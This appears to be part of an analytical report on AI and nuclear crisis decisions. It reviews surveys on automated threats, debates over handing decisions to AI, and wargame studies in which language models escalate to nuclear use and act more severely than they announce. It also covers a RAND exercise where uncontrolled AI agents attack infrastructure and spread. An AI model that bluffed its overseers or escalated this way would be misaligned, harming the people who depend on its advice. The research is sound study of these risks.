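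The officer in the bunker could stop a launch but had little information on which to base that decision. In the mid-1970s, nearly all the Soviet command centres that received a false automatic alert recognised the mistake and ignored it. But an officer told that nuclear weapons had exploded and that the leadership was silent would find it much harder to believe that nothing was wrong.

Perimeter was also a poor tool for brinkmanship, because the Soviet Union kept it secret. It was meant to guarantee retaliation if the leadership died. McGuire adds that Soviet leaders also built it because they did not trust their people to carry out a launch order. American officials generally expect their forces to obey, and have planned extensively for the loss of the president, so McGuire thinks removing people from the decision would add a lot of risk for very little benefit. On this reading, the one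 state that came close to automating a launch did so out of fear and mistrust, and no state has yet automated one to win concessions.

### Testing automated threats on voters and MPs

The three surveys by Schwartz and Horowitz are the best evidence on whether automation would help a state win concessions. All three used the same scenario, in which Russia threatens a nuclear strike if NATO attacks its forces in Estonia. The researchers compared a threat that Russian officials would carry out with one that an AI system would carry out automatically.

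| | First public survey | Second public survey | Survey of MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Told that a computer would make the final decision | Yes, in the automated version | No | No |
| Effect of automation on belief that Russia would strike if defied | 12.3 points higher | Higher | None found; about 39% in both versions |
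| Effect on willingness to defy Russia | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
| Effect on belief that Russia might strike by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The second survey was a harder test because its automated version left out the sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. It still said that AI would launch the weapon if sensors detected a NATO attack. Automation again made the public more likely to expect a strike. In their August 2026 summary, Schwartz and Horowitz report an increase of over 13 points among the public, which may come from this survey.

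The MPs, the group closest to power, gave answers that don't fit the theory that automation works by making a threat more believable. They found the automated threat no more believable, but were still less willing to defy it. The researchers suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in control, since nobody can bargain with it, and may have backed down to avoid the worst outcome. They also suggest that MPs might find it easier to justify a retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine, which would reduce the audience cost.

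Each MP read both versions, so some may have noticed what the researchers were comparing and answered differently because they felt they should. Schwartz and Horowitz used this design because so few MPs were available, and they cite research that defends it. But a nine-point difference among 117 people is a weak basis for predicting what a cabinet would do.

The surveys also left out the hardest part of making such a threat, which is getting the other side to believe it. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that Putin had given the order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. A real government would have to work this out for itself. Russia could hardly prove its claim by publishing the system's code, because its enemies would search the code for weaknesses. Russia would also have a reason to lie, since a false claim might win the same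 concessions without the risk of an accident.

That gives a leader a reason to pretend to delegate. A government could announce an automatic system, demonstrate it in a test and secretly keep a way to switch it off. If the other side believed the announcement, the leader would gain the credibility of an automatic threat and still be able to call it off. Schwartz and Horowitz note that leaders caught bluffing would find it harder to make such threats later, but a leader facing defeat may care little about future threats.

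A country's false claim that a computer can launch its nuclear weapons could still be dangerous. An opponent who believed it might attack the supposed computer or its communications, and the first country could mistake this for the start of a nuclear strike. Leaders on both sides would still hold the authority to launch, but a false belief about a machine would have caused the crisis.

Even assuming the claim is true and the other side believes it, the effects were modest. In the first survey, 42–47% of people still supported crossing Russia's red line. Some probably thought Russia was bluffing, and others may have considered abandoning a NATO ally far worse than the loss of 10 in the worked example. Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use. They expect the temptation to do so to be strongest for a state that is losing a conventional war or fears a strike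 on its leaders.

Automation did less to unite the target country against Russia than the researchers expected. It didn't significantly increase the public's sense of threat or its support for military spending, probably because both were already high after any nuclear threat. A leader considering automation would therefore have one less reason to hold back. But the strongest reason not to automate is still the risk of an accident, which better engineering would reduce.

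### When machines judge better than people

The argument from competence could apply even to crises without a ten-minute deadline or an attempt at nuclear blackmail, which is most of them. If AI systems came to judge crises better than leaders do, a leader who ignored them would be accepting avoidable disasters. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, compares this to self-driving cars. He would choose a Waymo over an ordinary human driver every time, and he expects that within five or ten years AI will do much of the work of gathering intelligence and choosing targets better than a tired 25-year-old.

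Suppose a president makes the right choice in 70 out of 100 crises. If a machine gets only 60 right, the president should ignore it whenever they disagree and nothing else is known about the case. If the machine improves to 90, a president who relies only on their own judgment makes 20 more mistakes per hundred crises than the machine would. A country that keeps people in control makes these extra mistakes, and a rival that lets machines decide may gain an advantage.

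But nobody could be confident that the machine was right 90% of the time. Self-driving cars have covered many millions of miles, so engineers can measure how often they crash, but a country may face only a handful of serious crises in a decade. Historians still argue about which choices in past crises were right. By a standard statistical calculation, it would take roughly 60 crises decided by the machine and another 60 decided by presidents to distinguish a 90% success rate from a 70% one. Simulations can supply more cases, but they reflect their designers' beliefs about how other governments behave.

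Vaddi objects that using nuclear weapons is a political decision. An adviser might say that destroying certain targets will force the enemy to surrender, but a president also has to consider whether the enemy's people will fight on and what will happen at home. Schneider gives the example of the strike on Iran's leadership. A computer might calculate a 97% chance that a bomb would kill the Supreme Leader, but be unable to predict who would replace him or whether unrest would follow.

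The example shows a limit of current forecasting that could change, and Vaddi accepts that AI may become fairly good at analysing political behaviour. The objection is stronger on the question of who has the right to choose. Vaddi says the American system was designed to include the president's own experience and feelings, and that governments could have handed a war plan to a computer long ago if they had wanted a purely technical decision.

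Objections based on the limits of today's technology are likely to weaken. McGuire notes that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, argued in its negotiations with the Pentagon that the technology for fully autonomous weapons was not yet ready, but did not oppose all such weapons. A government that keeps people in control only because machines are unreliable will have to reconsider as the machines improve.

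### Losing control without deciding to

Leaders might also lose control gradually, without handing it over at any one moment. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies have served people partly because they depended on people for work, taxes and military service. As AI takes over more of this work, institutions need people less and have less reason to respond to them. Competition pushes each organisation to adopt AI, since those that hold back fall behind. This can happen without any AI system seeking power or breaking its rules.

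A foreign ministry could hand crisis decisions to a machine without any law or order transferring them. It might start by using software to draft routine cables and end up using it to draft the whole response to a crisis. By then, the ministry might have stopped training officials who could write an alternative. The foreign minister could still reject the software's draft, but nobody would be able to prepare another before the deadline.

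The argument also applies to soldiers. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, as Soviet officers did when they received a false alert. A ruler with obedient machines needs far fewer people. That would increase the ruler's control at everyone else's expense, at least for a time. So in a dictatorship, automation might at first make it more likely that the leader decides.

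Crisis decisions are probably among the last that this process would reach. A company that ignores useful software can lose customers within months, but a government may go years without a crisis that shows any disadvantage of relying on people. Leaders also value power for its own sake. The process could move much faster among the staff who prepare these decisions, because they do that work often and a commander can see how much time the software saves.

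Whether people should hand over decisions to AI became a public dispute in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on a clash between the leaders of AI companies. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Axios's sources said many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than any person. Alexandr Wang of Meta had written three days earlier that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI had also warned against losing "agency and control".

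Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but thinks that even if it is true, a society should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He said the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI.

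This directly answers the argument from competence, because it would hold however good the machines became. But it concerns what people ought to do, and societies have often given up self-government for promises of order or security. A frightened public might accept a machine's decision in a crisis if it believed the alternative was war.

Amodei also distinguished between AI governing people and AI doing particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* cites a February interview in which he favoured handing control to AI where lives or safety are at stake. The two statements are consistent if he meant such tasks in the interview, but a crisis involves both kinds of decision. Shooting down an incoming missile looks like a task, and going to war is clearly an act of government. Choosing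 1,000 targets for the first day of a war could be described as either, and it may strongly influence how the other side responds.

Anthropic's work shows how far delegation can go while people keep the final authority. The company said in its stock-market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. But Amodei has said that he does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive leading models entirely on its own. Programmers can test code within minutes, so they have much better evidence of a machine's competence than a president would have in a crisis. A government therefore has even more reason than Anthropic to keep people in charge.

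Forecasts of AI progress give only rough guidance on timing, and past ones have been badly wrong. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected algorithms to take about 45 years to do mathematical research, but AI systems were producing original mathematical results by 2026. That error is a reason to be less confident that machines will remain poor at political judgment until well after 2030.

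However, governments may be slow to trust a machine even after it is good enough. Mathematicians can check a proof, but nobody can check advice about how another government will react until that government has reacted. Advice and planning can change fastest, especially if the Pentagon does install new models within 30 days of their release. Nuclear forces change much more slowly, since governments buy submarines and missiles to last for decades.

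Horowitz thinks the risk of accidents is greatest when armed forces are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system before its reliability problems are solved. Very slow progress would leave the system in the laboratory, but very fast progress would not necessarily be more dangerous, because it might fix the problems before many armed forces came to depend on the system. For planning and targeting, the United States may already be at the dangerous stage, since its defence secretary has ordered rapid deployment while accepting that alignment is imperfect.

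## How language models behave when they play the leader

Letting a language model advise a government or make its decisions could change the outcome of a crisis if the model would choose differently from a human leader. Since 2024, researchers have tested how models choose by having them play leaders and their advisers in simulated crises. The models often escalate, but how far depends heavily on the rules of the game, the wording of the instructions and which model is used.

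### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which eight copies of the same model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, from trade deals to nuclear strikes, and a separate model summarised the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times.

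All five models escalated early, even in a scenario that began without conflict. They did not clearly de-escalate over the 14 days, and they kept building up their armed forces although they could have disarmed. But GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never ordered a nuclear strike, and such strikes made up about 0.2% or less of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

The exception was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear strikes, and its output gave "We have it! Let's use it." as the reason for one of them. This suggests that much of the other models' restraint came from that kind of training. Rivera and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the tendency to escalate came from the models' training text, because scholars of international relations write more about how countries escalate conflicts than about how they de-escalate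 them.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national-security experts in a crisis game. The 214 experts, in 48 teams, faced a fictional crisis in which Chinese militia boats confront a US aircraft carrier group near Taiwan. The teams advised the president on how to respond and whether to use a new AI-enabled weapon, then advised again after the weapon misfired and killed members of the militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams of experts in the same game.

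GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for ten actions and GPT-4o for nine, so the newer models were no closer to the human pattern. The human teams also seemed slightly less likely to escalate after a de-escalatory first move. They took aggressive action in their second move 65% of the time, compared with 73–86% for the models, though the margins of error overlap.

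The larger difference was in how the teams reached their decisions. The simulated experts hardly ever disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to what the team chose. If one model played all of a leader's advisers, the leader would seem to be hearing from several advisers but would lose the protection that comes from their disagreement.

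### Nuclear crises between models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the King's College London study whose realism Singer questioned. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

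On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and separately chose its actual one, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options: eight kinds of concession, a return to pre-crisis positions, and 21 steps from diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of these options but no numbers ranking them.

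Once a model took any nuclear action, even a verbal one, there was a 5–15% chance that an accident would escalate its action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental. A side won by gaining a large enough lead in territory or by holding more territory when time ran out.

Payne distinguishes several levels of nuclear escalation. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level, and the share of all games in which at least one side reached it.

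| Level reached | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as an announcement that nuclear use is under consideration | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tactical use: a nuclear strike on a military target, or any higher step | 64% | 86% | 79% | 95% |
| Threat to destroy cities, or any higher step | 36% | 64% | 29% | 76% |
| All-out nuclear war | 14% | 0% | 7% | Three times |

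The figure 95% appears twice in the paper, which has caused confusion. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games, and at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95%. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* opens by saying that models launched nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios, then gives 95% as the share with nuclear signalling. It also attributes Gemini's figure for tactical use to GPT-5.2.

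All-out nuclear war, which neither figure refers to, happened three times. Gemini deliberately chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and an accident raised it to the top of the ladder. The figure for tactical use may be slightly too high, because the ladder puts threats to destroy cities above tactical strikes. A model that made such a threat without firing anything would still be counted as having used tactical weapons.

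Even so, the models used nuclear weapons far more readily than any government has since 1945. They seemed to treat total destruction as the main danger to avoid, whereas governments have tried to avoid any nuclear use at all. Only one game had no tactical nuclear use. In that game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond signalling.

The models' threats rarely worked, and opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. The models also did not reliably do what they announced. Claude usually did what it said when the stakes were low, but at nuclear levels it usually went further than it had announced. Its opponents could see this in the record of past turns but did not adjust. A government facing a rival advised by such a model could not safely base its plans on the rival's declared intentions.

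### What deadlines do

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it had a deadline. In games without one, it typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. In games with one, it typically threatened to destroy cities or went further. Against other models, it lost all four open-ended games and won six of eight with deadlines. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with deadlines. The average severity of Claude's and Gemini's actions hardly changed with a deadline.

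In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, and its opponent, Gemini, came to treat its threats as bluffs. One turn before the deadline, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as strictly limited to military targets. An accident then escalated the strikes to all-out nuclear war. An official who had tested the model only in slow-moving crises would have badly misjudged how it behaves in a fast one.

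However, the scenarios that set deadlines also described alarming situations. In one, the side that hesitated faced total annihilation. Another mentioned the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons, and then said that "all options must be considered". Payne accepts that the study cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran a cleaner test of time limits. Two copies of a model repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for each copy were attacking while the other did nothing, peace, both attacking, and doing nothing while the other attacked. Every version of the game lasted at most ten rounds, but only some of the models were told about this limit.

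War broke out in 65% of games when the models did not know how long the game would last, and in all of them when the models knew it had ten rounds. Game theorists would expect this because the last round has no future cooperation to protect, so each side should attack. Each side can foresee that, which gives it reason to attack in the ninth round, and so on back to the first. Adding a third player raised the share of games ending in war to 81%, while letting two players exchange public messages reduced it to 42.5%, even though the messages were not binding.

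The result fits Payne's finding about GPT-5.2, and it gives some support to the case for hotlines between governments that use AI. But Chupilkin warns against applying the results directly to states. Real governments seldom know that their dealings with each other will end on a particular date.

### Why the models made no concessions

In Payne's 21 games, no model chose any of the eight concessions, even a symbolic one. The mildest action models took was returning to pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or about 7% of the time. They de-escalated only by using less force. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to yield, or that they may treat any concession as fatal to their reputation.

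The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. Whichever side took the more severe action on a turn generally gained territory, and territory decided the winner. Suppose a model is behind on the last turn. It will certainly lose if it holds back, but a nuclear strike gives it a 30% chance of overtaking its opponent. The strike is the better move in the game because a nuclear victory counts the same as any other, whereas a president would also have to consider how many people the strike would kill.

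The Cuban missile crisis ended with a trade in which the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, and the United States promised not to invade the island and offered to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey. In Payne's game, a side could propose a ceasefire, but no deal could make both sides better off because one side's gain in territory was always the other's loss. The models made no concessions in a game that punished yielding, which does not show that they would reject a bargain that served both countries.

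*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests language models with multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy. Researchers from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision systems, published it in August 2026. They also reran a small sample with an extra option, "None of the above", which let models write their own answer. On arms control, models chose this option in 14 of 24 cases, and in all 14 they proposed to cooperate on certain conditions.

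### How the answer changes with the question

The main part of the benchmark covers 151 scenarios, which the researchers turned into more than 9,500 questions by changing the country or adding a sentence about the danger. Eight models answered each question five times. In the crisis scenarios, they could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8–22% depending on the model. These rates are lower than Payne's, but the two studies measure different things. Here the models answered single questions, so a crisis had no time to build, whereas one of Payne's games could last dozens of turns and counted as nuclear if a model used nuclear weapons on any of them. If the chance of nuclear use were 2% on each turn, a 20-turn game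 would have about a one-in-three chance of going nuclear.

The models often gave different answers to the same question. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. On such a question, a model might advise one official to threaten nuclear force and advise a colleague to hold back. Consistency does not make a model safe, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers in crises and also chose nuclear use most often.

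Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, but in about 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because some of it may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines. They did not ask human experts the same questions, so the results cannot show whether officials would be more or less willing than the models to make nuclear threats.

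The language a model reasons in can affect its advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a conflict. The opponent had no nuclear weapons, and a launch would win the conflict immediately, without retaliation. The instructions said the leadership expected to win and did not mention civilians or morality.

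When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93% of runs in English but 17% in Japanese. In a further test, the model's country was already winning easily, and Touchent kept the question in English but told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. It also mentioned moral costs more often when reasoning in Japanese. Touchent thinks this may reflect how Japanese texts discuss the atomic bombings, but outsiders cannot inspect the training data to check. On this evidence, officials in Tokyo and Washington could get different advice from the same model about the same crisis.

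All three of these nuclear studies tested GPT-5.2. It recommended a launch in 93–100% of Touchent's runs, regardless of language and even when its side was winning easily. In Payne's games, it never deliberately chose all-out war against a nuclear-armed opponent. On the benchmark, it almost never chose to use nuclear weapons. Calling the model a hawk or a dove based on any one of these results would be misleading.

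If the set-up has this much effect, users may be able to make models more cautious. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They scored every action, giving more escalatory ones higher scores, and tried two simple changes.

Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, cut the average escalation score by 48%. An added instruction of fewer than 50 words, which told the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted, cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature.

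Their results show that some of the escalation in the earlier study was easy to prevent. But they tested only one small model in one scenario, and escalation still grew over the 14 days. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model and lost every game against the others, which learned that they could safely pressure it. A leader might not want an adviser that always recommends restraint. Users can also make a model more aggressive with a single sentence, just as they can make it calmer.

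Someone has to choose the model, its settings and its instructions. If a president relied on the model's advice, whoever made those choices would influence the crisis, perhaps without knowing it. A junior official or a contractor might make them for reasons that have nothing to do with war, such as price.

### Comparing models with people

Most of these studies compare models with one another, so they cannot show whether people would have done better in the same game. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of American MBA students. Three of the four simulations dealt with international tensions, over the Middle East, Taiwan and the Arctic, and the fourth with a wildfire in the United States. Each group played a government or organisation and chose among prepared economic, security and political actions.

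In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25–54% of the time. In the second, this fell to 16–33%, about the same as the roughly 17–33% expected from picking at random among three to six options. The models' choices also became more severe, even though their explanations focused mainly on stability, cooperation and reducing risk. Peaceful language from a model is therefore weak evidence that its advice is peaceful, as GPT-5.2's "limited" nuclear strikes also suggest.

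The study does not report how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other. If they would also have agreed about 30% of the time, the models differed from the students no more than another group of students would have. Neither the students nor the experts in Lamparth and colleagues' game were heads of government.

Comparing models with real leaders is even harder. No leader has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis between nuclear powers, but the record covers only about 80 years and includes some luck. Payne suggests that the taboo on nuclear use may look strong only because no crisis has yet put enough pressure on it. Real leaders also knew that they and their families might die, whereas a model has nothing at stake and people in a wargame have little. To find out how fear affects decisions, researchers would need to compare models with people in the same game, and even then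 the game would not frighten people as a real crisis would.

The simulations also leave out domestic politics, except as background. Some of Payne's scenarios included warnings that allies would defect or that the regime might fall, but no voters could remove a model from office and no general could refuse its order. It is unclear which way this distorts the results, because a model loses no public support either by retreating or by starting an unpopular war.

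Most of the games also leave out the human leader a model would advise. A president might reject a recommendation to launch, or accept it too readily because of automation bias. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the systems that officials would actually use, because added documents, tools and instructions may change a model's behaviour.

AI companies have since released more capable models than the ones in these studies, and past results give little basis for predicting how the new ones behave. Newer models do not consistently escalate less. GPT-4 escalated much less than GPT-3.5 in the 2024 simulations, but in Touchent's test, when neither side was ahead, Claude Haiku 4.5 launched in 33% of English runs, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 93%, and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. A government would have to test each new model before relying on it, and the Pentagon's 30-day target leaves little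 time for that.

### Would AI have started a war in 1962 or 1983?

Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings argues from history against letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. He asks what an AI system trained on the ideas, doctrines and procedures of the time would have done in the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet false alarm of September 1983 and the NATO exercise later that year that alarmed Soviet leaders. In each case, he argues, the system might well have chosen a course that led to war, and a person's judgment proved better than the doctrine.

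The Cuban missile crisis is the most persuasive case. Almost all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on the Soviet missile sites, and American officials did not know how many nuclear weapons were already on the island. An AI system trained on official thinking might have advised destroying the missiles before they became operational. Kennedy, who had seen combat in the Second World War and had watched his government bungle the Bay of Pigs invasion the year before, chose a naval blockade and private diplomacy. The crisis also had something like a deadline, since the missiles would soon be ready to fire, and deadlines made GPT-5.2 much more aggressive.

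But the advisers who urged Kennedy to order air strikes were human too. An AI system that gave the same advice would have been no worse than most of his advisers, and he could have overruled it as he overruled them. The example shows the danger of letting AI make the final decision, but not that AI advice would have been worse than the human advice he received.

The false alarm of 1983 fits the argument less well. O'Hanlon says Soviet doctrine probably required immediate retaliation for any incoming attack. But according to Podvig, Soviet leaders planned to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating, so an AI system trained on that plan would have had a reason to wait too. An AI system trained to interpret the satellite data might still have confirmed the false attack, as the algorithm of the day did, but confirming an attack was separate from deciding to launch.

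O'Hanlon also chose three cases in which people decided well, which makes human judgment look more reliable than it is. A list of human mistakes, such as the *Vincennes* crew's, would make machines look better. O'Hanlon accepts that a very good AI system might have advised restraint in all three crises, perhaps more reliably than some people.

His imagined system is also quite unlike a current language model, whose training text includes both Cold War doctrine and decades of criticism of it. Asking such a model what it would have done in 1962 wouldn't settle the matter either, because its training text also includes accounts of how the crisis ended. A fairer test would disguise the crisis, give the same briefing to many officials and many copies of a model, and include the option of a private trade.

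## Who controls escalation when AI causes the crisis

Most crisis experiments with language models use familiar scenarios, such as a standoff near Taiwan, with AI as the leader or an adviser. But a crisis can also start when two governments quarrel over AI itself, or when an AI system does damage on its own. In both cases, leaders would depend heavily on the companies that build the technology. In the second, leaders might also have no opponent to threaten or bargain with.

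### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that feared a rival's lead in AI could try to steal or wreck the rival's work. The best-known scheme for managing this danger is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. The paper argues that a state building a highly capable AI threatens other states whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, so they have reason to threaten sabotage, from covert operations that spoil a model's training to physical attacks on data centres. If every state expects this, the paper argues, none will dare to bid openly for an AI monopoly. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy.

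*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes sabotage escalating from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. The threat of sabotage alone might make countries restrain their own AI projects. But this deterrence would be stable only if each side could see what the other was building and had the means to sabotage it.

People would make all the main decisions in this scheme. The leaders of the state that is ahead would decide how far its AI projects may go. The rival's leaders would decide whether a project has become intolerable and whether to attack it. If they attacked, the state that was attacked would have to work out who was responsible and how to respond.

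Suppose a government thinks a rival's project has a probability p of producing a decisive advantage, which would do the government 1,000 in damage. Sabotage has a 20% chance of preventing this. The rival has a 50% chance of identifying the saboteur and retaliating, which would do 40 in damage. Sabotage then avoids an expected loss of 200p but adds an expected loss of 20, so it looks worthwhile if p is above 10%. This threshold changes a great deal if one of the other figures changes.

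| Assumption | Sabotage looks worthwhile if p is above |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 10% |
| Sabotage has a 5% chance of working, instead of 20% | 40% |
| The rival's advantage would cost 200, instead of 1,000 | 50% |
| The victim is certain to identify the saboteur | 20% |

A leader could not check any of these figures personally. Intelligence agencies would have to estimate them, partly from what AI companies say about their own progress.

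### Objections to the scheme

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, doubts that the scheme would be effective or stable. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that red lines for AI development are unclear and hard to monitor, and that sabotage may not stop progress. If sabotage seldom works, governments have less reason to attempt it, as the second row of the table shows. But the scheme is meant to restrain rivals, and the threat of sabotage would then restrain them less.

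*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the scheme works only if the key people on each side already believe in it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as a person. A leader who didn't consider building AGI a provocation might see sabotage as an unprovoked attack. The paper concedes that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of escalation.

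In reply, AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that a losing state would have much to fear, because a rival with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might quickly develop weapons that undermine even nuclear deterrence.

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about how real such fears are. RAND, an American research organisation, published their papers with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. In one of them, Fearon, whose earlier work explained audience costs, argues that AGI would not make it safe to invade a properly armed nuclear state, because it would provide neither a reliable way to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once nor a perfect defence against them. A government that agreed would have much less reason to take extreme measures against a rival's AI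 project, as in the third row of the table.

But leaders act on what they believe. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the same collection that expectations about AGI matter more for deterrence than how close anyone is to building it. Mueller therefore advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. The US government can't do much to prevent such exaggeration, because companies' claims get more attention and exaggerating helps them attract investment. An AI company could therefore make sabotage more likely by exaggerating what its product can do.

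Mueller also points out that deterrence is weakest against small, deniable attacks. Nobody could bombard American data centres anonymously, but a saboteur who corrupted a training run might expect to escape detection. Sabotage of this kind would probably do less damage, though a minor clash can grow into a major war. Better attribution would help deter such attacks, and Mueller sees no obvious drawback to it.

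China might also not want to sabotage American projects. Its leaders might let American companies go first, steal what research they could, and try to put the technology to better use. Sabotage would then damage something they hoped to copy.

Other RAND researchers have proposed alternatives that rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, without trying to slow anyone's progress. Resilience conflicts with one version of MAIM, in which countries reassure each other by leaving their AI infrastructure open to attack. Mueller notes that the United States would find this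 hard to arrange because private companies own most of its AI infrastructure.

### Advisers in an AI race

RAND has tested how advisers might handle such a dispute in its "Day After" exercises, in which players discuss an imagined AI crisis and recommend a course of action to the US president. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says the centre has run hundreds of broadly similar simulations.

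*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one exercise. Players first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it said amounted to AGI, and asked for direct government support.

The players' recommendations depended on what they believed about the technology. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that could destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

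This supports Mueller's point about beliefs. It also shows how much influence a company could have without formal authority. The players had to judge whether the American company's claim was true, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. Without that ability, a president might have to take the word of a company that was asking for money or other help.

### A cyberattack with no known author

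*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another exercise that RAND designed around harm by an AI system. The exercise ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Players acted as members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group in the National Security Council that advises the president, and a facilitator acted as national security adviser. Each session lasted two hours, and the players needed no preparation.

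The four sessions had 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the last session were current or former officials, but only one of the 12 in the third was.

In the first turn, a cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. The players did not know who was responsible, but they had to advise the president on how to respond and prevent further attacks.

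The second turn was set a week later. Investigators had by then established that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents, whose goals were unknown, were spreading through computer systems around the world and had begun to take over factories.

In all four sessions, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. They spent much of the first turn discussing whether China was behind the attack, and their conclusion completely changed what they wanted from Beijing.

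| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
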